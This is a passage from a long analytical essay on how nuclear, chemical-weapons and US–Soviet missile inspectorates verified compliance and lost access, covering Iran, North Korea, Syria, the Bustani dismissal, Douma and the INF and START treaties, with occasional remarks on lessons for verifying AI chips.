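Inspectors report what they find to the director general, who reports to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires the Board to inform all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the Board made that finding about Iran in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions. The sanctions came almost four years after the first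 visit to Natanz, partly because Britain, France and Germany had been trying to negotiate a halt to enrichment.

The agency has no spies and has continued to rely on national intelligence services. In September 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed the Fordow site, which their intelligence services had been watching for some time. Iran had hurriedly told the agency about it days earlier. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which Israel shared with the agency. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites. According to Ynet, Iran has failed since 2019 to give "technically credible answers" about where that uranium came from and where it is now.

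North Korea shows more clearly what inspectors can discover for themselves. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so laboratories could tell when North Korea had separated the samples. They concluded that it had done so at least three times. The inspectors had detected the false declaration themselves, but they needed satellite photographs from the United States to find two hidden sites that probably held nuclear waste. When the agency asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council only urged it to reconsider. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

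### The 2015 deal and the loss of access

In July 2015 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment and gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. It also resumed applying the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. If Iran objected to an inspection of a suspicious site, a set procedure was supposed to settle the dispute within 24 days. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this additional work at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

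The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* reports that Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019, slowly at first, and moved faster after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iran's parliament then passed a law to end the additional inspections.

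In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on declaring new plants early. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that year. In 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and in 2023 it barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The remaining inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the growing stock of enriched uranium, but they could no longer see how many centrifuges Iran was making.

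On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities there on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law.

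Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. Later that month UN sanctions came back into force, and in November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 26 February 2026 Grossi attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva to advise on verification. Two days later the United States and Israel began a second war, and inspections stopped again.

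### Continuity of knowledge

In June 2025 the agency lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken evidence from seals, cameras and regular visits that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. Suppose inspectors weigh and seal a cylinder of uranium in May. If the seal is intact in June and the camera shows that nobody has touched the cylinder, they can trust the May figure. If they cannot return for a year and a half, they know only what it held in May.

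Inspectors who regain access can weigh whatever Iran shows them and start a new count, but they cannot observe the months they missed. If they found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the other 41, about enough for one nuclear weapon, might be under rubble, have leaked away as gas, or be in a hidden plant. Before the strikes, a gap of this size would have been strong evidence that Iran had diverted uranium. Now damage from the strikes provides an innocent explanation that inspectors would find very hard to rule out.

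The history of the centrifuges is even harder to reconstruct. Inspectors have not seen the workshops that make them since February 2021, and Iran could have produced many machines without causing a discrepancy in any uranium account, a problem that would also arise in counting AI chips. Iran's own records might help, but inspectors would have no independent observations from those years to check them against.

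In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could no longer verify the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, separating plutonium and working on heavy water, as the Security Council required. It also did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared shortly before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant, but the war prevented it.

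The agency's commercial satellite images showed regular traffic early in 2026 at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* that Israel has told the United States that Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Iran denies any nuclear activity there. The agency cannot confirm or dismiss the Israeli claim because it has never inspected the site.

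### The June 2026 memorandum and access since

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 that declared the war over and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Axios' *READ* (2026) reproduces the text as an American official read it to reporters. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but they left the method, the timetable and the future of enrichment to the final settlement. Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

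The memorandum gave no date for inspectors to return, and within days the parties contradicted each other. US Vice President JD Vance said that talks on inspections would start that week. Iranian Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi replied that there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that the final agreement would settle the question. Grossi had warned in April that without detailed verification the two governments would have only "an illusion of an agreement". *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that he insisted inspections would happen.

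Both governments broke the ceasefire, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station since the war began in February. The agency said in its 13 November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It did not accuse Iran of diversion and has offered no evidence of it. Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually, without waiting for a political settlement.

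Iran has rejected that order of events. Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors could enter the bombed facilities only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met. TASS's *IAEA cannot demand access to Iranian nuke sites until it condemns attacks* reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added on 29 November that the agency must first condemn the strikes. In early December, Araghchi said diplomacy was possible if Washington was serious, but an American official said no talks were taking place.

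### Iran's complaints about the agency

Iran's most serious charge is that inspections helped the countries that bombed it. According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran accuses Grossi of giving the United States and Israel sensitive information about its sites. Iranian officials also say that inspectors' findings could help select future targets, and Gharibabadi has suggested that the real purpose of visiting the damaged plants is to learn how well American weapons worked.

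No one has published evidence that Grossi passed on secrets, but the attackers did not need a leak to benefit from the agency's work. The United States sits on the Board, Israel is a member of the agency, and the agency's reports to members described Iran's plants, machines and uranium in detail. Iran's fear about inspections of damaged sites is also reasonable, since a survey of a bombed enrichment hall would be useful to the air force that bombed it. The risk had a precedent in Iraq, where American agencies used UN inspections as cover for spying.

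The timing of the Board's decision in June 2025 also made the agency look complicit in Israel's attack. But Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said he had ordered preparations for an attack the previous November, so the decision can hardly have caused it, though it probably made the attack easier to defend in public. Grossi said a few days into the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

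Eslami's demand for a condemnation is partly about wording. On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Grossi reminded the Board of resolutions that call an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law. In June 2026 he called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026). But he has avoided directly condemning the United States and Israel. Iran sees a double standard. Grossi replies that Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so does not have Iran's obligations. This explains why inspectors treat the two countries differently, but not why he is cautious about naming attackers.

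Money may explain some of it. Iran's mission in Vienna points out that the United States threatened the agency's budget to protect Israel from suspension after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States did withhold its contribution for several months in 1982 and 1983, after the agency's annual conference had rejected Israel's credentials. This was fiscal accountability in Grant and Keohane's terms, and it gave a large funder far more influence than Iran could have.

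### Western complaints, and who was slow

Western and Israeli critics say that the agency is too slow and cannot make Iran obey. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, that he said held nuclear material. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, replied that it did not take any information at face value and had to assess it first. Inspectors took samples there only the following February, after Iran had removed containers from the site, but they still found uranium. The events in Iraq in 2003 show why an inspectorate should check tips from governments, but five months was long enough for Iran to remove most of the evidence.

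Governments caused most of the later delay. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and was then obliged to tell the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) acknowledges that the Board's members put this off for fifteen months to give Iran time to cooperate. The statement, made on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, said of Grossi and his staff, "They have done their job – it’s time that the Board do the same." The Board finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any new penalty in the Security Council.

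| Problem | How it came to light | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Secret enrichment work before 2003 | Exiles exposed a plant, then inspectors uncovered the history | Negotiated, then imposed UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Fordow, 2009 | National intelligence services | Tightened UN sanctions in 2010 |
| Uranium traces at undeclared sites, from 2019 | Inspectors, with help from Israeli intelligence | Found Iran in breach in 2025 and reported it to the Council in 2026 |
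| Enrichment to 60 per cent, from 2021 | Iran announced it and inspectors measured it | Failed to negotiate a new deal; Israel and the United States bombed the plants in 2025 |
| Uranium missing from the count since June 2025 | Inspectors reported that they could not verify it | Reached a memorandum in 2026 but no final deal |

In the first two cases the inspectors failed at detection, and national intelligence or other outsiders did better. In the later cases governments had ample warning. The agency reported Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent every few months for four years.

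The 2015 deal included an unusual way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not block the move, but they rejected it as invalid, which weakened the sanctions in practice because the clause could not make them enforce it.

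Twelve days of bombing, which did not depend on the Council, damaged Iran's enrichment plants more than two decades of resolutions had. The bombing also ended the only regular measurements of the uranium that most worried the attackers. In November 2026 a reporter asked Grossi about a $20 million reward the United States was offering for information on Iran's nuclear programme. He declined to comment but said that the most credible information came from inspectors, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

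## The chemical weapons inspectorate under pressure from its members

Iran could keep inspectors out of its bombed plants because the IAEA has no practical way to enter a site against a government's wishes. The governments that wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to give their own inspectorate a stronger position. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened in The Hague in 1997 and now has 193 member states, none with a veto. All members meet yearly as the Conference of the States Parties, and a 41-member Executive Council supervises the OPCW's work between meetings. Both bodies decide important questions by a two-thirds majority.

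### Destruction, industry and challenge inspections

The chemical convention requires every member to declare and destroy its chemical weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The country that owns the weapons destroys them and pays for it. OPCW inspectors compare the munitions with the country's declaration, watch them enter the plant and confirm that the process has destroyed the agent.

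Inspectors also visit private chemical companies, most of which have never made a weapon. The convention groups chemicals into three schedules by risk. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics. According to guidance from the American Chemical Society, governments declare the plants that produce these chemicals, and inspectors check that the declarations are accurate. This experience inside private firms is one reason some researchers want a body like the OPCW for AI.

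When a member demands a challenge inspection of another, the Executive Council can block it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused government can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country and may cover equipment or switch off computers to protect secrets, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* points out that the inspection need not take place in the suspect's own country. Another member could request one in Ukraine to look for evidence of Russian chemical attacks.

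No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused would have several days to remove evidence. If the inspectors then found nothing, they would seem to have cleared a guilty government. The accused could also retaliate by asking to see the accuser's military laboratories. For years the United States accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. In October 2023 seven members, including the United States, used a milder procedure and formally asked Russia to explain reports that it was using chemical weapons in Ukraine. According to FDD (2024), an American think tank, five more members joined the request and Russia denied the allegation. After almost thirty years without a challenge inspection, requesting one would look like a grave diplomatic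 attack, which further discourages members from doing so.

The United States also claimed a right to refuse inspections, which the convention does not give it. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (U.S. Congress, 1998) lets the president turn inspectors away from any American facility if he decides that the inspection may threaten national security. It also forbids the OPCW to take samples out of the country for analysis. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the convention thought blocking a challenge inspection would violate its basic premise, and feared that other countries would copy the American exemption. The act also provides for sanctions of at least ten years on a foreign inspector whose actions make the US government liable for damages.

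A president who used the exemption would still break the convention, since a national law cannot cancel a treaty obligation. No president has had to use it, and the United States hosted a trial challenge inspection in 2001. But the law makes it harder for the country to insist that another government open its most secret sites.

### The end of the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile, a rocket filled with sarin. The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. According to OPCW (2023), inspectors had seen 72,304 tonnes destroyed since 1997. No other international inspectorate has overseen the elimination of so many weapons. The United States finished eleven years after the convention's final deadline, but other members accepted the delay because the country kept inspectors on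 site and reported its progress.

The inspectors could verify only what governments showed them. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia either hid some nerve agent or made more, and inspectors at its destruction plants would not have seen either.

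### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, until 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, a Geneva court that hears employment disputes at international organisations, describes what followed.

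On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, so the motion fell well short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then secured a special session of the Conference, where abstentions would not count. The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. According to Bustani, it also threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

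Bustani believed that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and might have weakened the American case for the 2003 war. John Bolton, the State Department official who had accused six countries of running secret germ programmes, led the campaign against him and insisted that the problem was mismanagement. The tribunal did not consider whether Iraq was the motive, and no independent body tested the management charges before the vote.

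In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It accepted that the members had called the special session correctly, but found that they had given only a vague "lack of confidence" as their reason and had not let him defend himself before an impartial body. The judges reasoned that an organisation's officials would be exposed to political pressure if members could dismiss its head whenever they liked. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the judges treated Bustani as a trustee with duties to his office, whereas the United States had treated him as an agent.

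The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He did not ask for his job back, and a successor already held it. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had demanded. The United States had abused its position in the organisation, with the help of 47 governments that voted with it and 43 that abstained. Despite the award, later directors-general had seen what might happen if they lost American support.

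### Syria joins and keeps using gas

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts, in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention to avoid them, according to *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 locations. By June 2014, an international operation had shipped the declared chemicals out of the country during the civil war. Whelan (2026), a former inspector who now accuses the organisation of covering up evidence about a later attack, calls this "the OPCW at its best".

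The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. Governments do not have to declare chlorine because it has so many ordinary uses, but the convention forbids anyone to use it as a weapon. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place, but the mission could not name the attackers. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify them. The inquiry blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

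Russia, Assad's main ally, vetoed an extension of the inquiry on 24 October 2017. Two days later the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia objected that they had never visited the town. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, but they had stayed away because it was too dangerous. Russia vetoed two further proposals in November, and the inquiry closed. Russia had used its position in another organisation, the UN Security Council, to end an investigation of its ally, and the OPCW had not abused any power.

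Russia also tried to hack the OPCW. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into its wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. At the time the OPCW was dealing with the poisoning of the Skripals in Salisbury and a new attack in Syria. The next day Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, read from a confidential laboratory report and suggested that a different chemical, BZ, had poisoned the Skripals. The commentary *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026) recounts the OPCW's explanation that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to test the laboratory.

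### Naming attackers without the Security Council

In June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that this went beyond the convention and took over the Security Council's role. Fewer than half of all members had voted in favour, so the objection had some political force. But the members had decided openly under their usual voting rules, and the new investigators did not simply follow Western interests, since they later blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack as well.

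In their first report, in April 2020, they held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A year later the Conference, where no member has a veto, suspended Syria's voting rights, a small penalty for the crime.

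Members have also voted against Russia. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time to win a seat on the Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, compared with 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The same month, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine.

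### The dispute over Douma

More than 40 people died in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed a Syrian chemical attack and bombed three sites a week later, before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the town. One target was a research centre where OPCW inspectors had found no banned activity the previous year. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. That would at least have tested their claim about the site before they destroyed it.

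The mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors disputed how it had reached this conclusion. Ian Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found in the town, and thought they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft, complained about missing medical evidence. In June 2018 he and his colleagues had consulted German military toxicologists, who thought that the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine. The final report mentioned neither their opinion nor the meeting.

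Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the two men, argues that rebels may have staged the scene to provoke Western air strikes. Whelan's own charge is narrower. He says he was challenging how the investigation was conducted, and he blames a few senior officials for serving outside powers. He points out that one of the officials who controlled access to the director-general had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria.

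The OPCW replied in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) that Henderson was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had not seen all its evidence. Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work, and he had agreed in writing to the interim report. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and he was there for only the first of them. In late 2018 the mission consulted three outside experts on engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The investigators found that both men had disclosed confidential information, but could not show that either had leaked Henderson's study to the website that published it.

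In January 2023 the team that names perpetrators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders. A different toxicologist told the team that the symptoms were, overall, consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming seen in videos.

Whelan challenged his punishment before the tribunal that had ruled for Bustani, who is now one of his supporters. In late 2025 the tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process, ordered it to withdraw its decision against Whelan and awarded him €20,000. The tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma. But in its defence to the tribunal, the OPCW acknowledged that the final report had left out the toxicologists' information. It also produced an email in which the director-general's chief of staff passed on an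 instruction "to not engage with this person".

The balance of evidence still favours a chlorine attack. Those who say it was staged have to explain how more than 40 people died if neither chlorine nor a nerve agent killed them, and Henderson's study does not rebut the later work by specialists who had more of the evidence. In January 2025, after Assad had fallen, medical workers from Douma told Agence France-Presse that Assad's officials had pressed them to give false testimony. The OPCW nevertheless treated Whelan unfairly and was wrong to leave out expert advice that contradicted its finding. It could have published the advice without naming the experts and explained why it disagreed. Its secrecy made the report easy for Russia to attack. As late as 2025 the Russian delegate told the Security Council that the Douma report involved "direct forgery", according to the United Nations' *International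 Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The inspectors had long suspected that Syria's declaration was false. Of the 26 questions they had raised about it since 2014, 19 were still open, and they now believed that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. A sample from one site they visited in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, according to OPCW (2026).

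In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets in Syria. cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* reports that some resembled the weapons used in Ghouta, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The Syrian authorities said they had arrested 18 people linked to the old programme. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

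The discoveries confirm that the inspectors were right to refuse to certify Syria's declaration, but also show how little they could do about their suspicions. Assad's government hid weapons from them for eleven years while belonging to a treaty that allowed any member to demand a search.

The inspectors may lose access to Syria's weapons sites for lack of money, even though the Syrian government is now asking them to stay. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the new director-general, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing and that the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve. She planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution. The State Department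 declined to discuss specific payments but said it wanted the OPCW to fulfil its mission and spend efficiently, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). The Trump administration has left dues unpaid at many international bodies, and it has made no public demand of the OPCW like the one the organisation faced in 2002.

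## American and Soviet inspectors checking each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their missile treaties themselves, without an international inspectorate like the one OPCW members share. Each government trained its own inspectors, sent them to the other's bases and decided for itself what their findings meant. The inspections ran from 1988 until 2020, with one short gap, and helped the two countries destroy thousands of missiles. They stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, because relations between the two governments had collapsed.

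### Why the first treaties had no inspectors

The agreements of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check it, as Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

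Inspections are harder to agree on, because an officer who comes to count missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one government monitors another that may be secretly arming. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring government would rather abandon the deal and attack or build more weapons.

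Leaving aside a discount for future payoffs, the first condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that a cheat would lose, G is the gain from a successful programme, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. The monitors then need at least a one-in-three chance of noticing the programme in each period if G is 50, and about an 89 per cent chance if G is 100.

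The second condition limits how high τ can be. If any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of catching a programme would also expose the country to a surprise attack, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspectors. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and officials did not want France to learn how little a British promise of military help was worth. Coe and Vaynman also use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed UN inspectors. This explanation is convincing for Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices, but until 1995 Iraq also had weapons programmes to hide.

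By the 1980s the superpowers wanted to limit truck-mounted missiles, which could move at night and escape satellites. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet officers might have learned about stealth technology. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for much less access, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman count the resulting treaty as a success for their theory, but it is weaker evidence than the naval treaties because Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations could explain both the treaty and Soviet leaders' new view of the risks of inspections.

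### How the 1987 inspections worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the two governments carried it out.

The two governments began by exchanging lists of every missile, launcher and site. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited about 160 sites and checked the lists against what they found. After that, each government had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report any movement of missiles within 48 hours after completing it. Inspectors from the other side watched workers crush, burn, cut up or blow up the missiles, and went back to confirm that the empty bases had closed.

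Short-notice visits guarded against cheating between these scheduled steps. The visiting government gave at least 16 hours' warning that a team of up to ten was coming, without saying where it would go. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team named a site. The hosts then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving it and nine hours to get the inspectors there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, the team could choose among 72 sites in the western Soviet Union, so both countries kept military aircraft ready. The inspection lasted up to 24 hours. Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first and ten a year by the end, for a total of 185.

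Much of the procedure existed to protect secrets. The hosts examined the visitors' equipment on arrival. If the inspectors wanted a photograph, their escort took it with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each side. When inspectors found a missile or its launch container, they could look at it from outside and measure it. Inspectors reported only facts and any unresolved questions, and had no authority to say whether the other country was breaking the treaty. The governments made that judgement and could discuss it in a joint commission.

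By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Over 13 years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Americans carried out more because they had 133 sites to check, compared with 31 for the other side. The new American inspection agency had an annual budget of $120 million, a large sum for a treaty between two parties.

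### Monitors at the factory gates

The treaty also had to prevent new production, which was difficult at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains. The missile factory there had stopped assembling the banned SS-20 but still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

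Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory and watched its gates day and night. They could patrol the factory's fence and measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could never enter it. An X-ray machine showed the size of a missile in its canister without revealing the rest of the design. Eight times a year the inspectors could also pick a canister and have the Soviet staff open it. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made motors for an American missile.

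The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute. Soviet officials worried about radiation safety and about how the machine stored its images, and one week in March they refused to let the Americans scan three railcars carrying missile stages. The US Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries met at Votkinsk for five days, and the scanning went ahead. No neutral body took part. The two governments could settle it quickly because both wanted the treaty to work.

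### Counting warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It limited warheads, but inspectors did not have to count every one because each missile counted as carrying the maximum number for its type. If a type could carry ten warheads, each missile of that type counted as ten, even if it held four. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the two sides also exchanged telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits during a test flight, to check what a missile could do.

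New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, replaced this rule with a count of the warheads actually on the missiles. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their shape but not their number.

Checking one missile at a time can deter cheating if there are enough inspections. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, a random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and ten independent checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. Bombers were an exception to the exact warhead count, because each counted as one warhead even if it could carry many more.

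| | INF Treaty, 1987 | START, 1991 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 6,000 warheads | 1,550 deployed warheads |
| How it counted warheads | It counted missiles only | Maximum for each type of missile | Actual number on each missile, and one per bomber |
| Check at Votkinsk | American monitors at the gates | American monitors at the gates | 48 hours' notice before a missile left |
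| Last inspections | 2001 | 2009 | 2020 |

The American monitors left Votkinsk when START expired in 2009. Under New START, the Russians instead gave notice before a missile left the factory, so that American satellites could look for it. Each missile also had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against the shared database.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. They made 328 between them, and by early 2020 they had exchanged 19,852 notifications, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports. The notifications continued after the inspections stopped, passing 25,000 by early 2023. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This was peer accountability in Grant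 and Keohane's sense, because either side could punish obstruction by obstructing in return.

### How violations came to light

National intelligence services, rather than inspectors, found the two most important violations. The first was a Soviet breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country might help to guide interceptors. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing north-east across Soviet territory.

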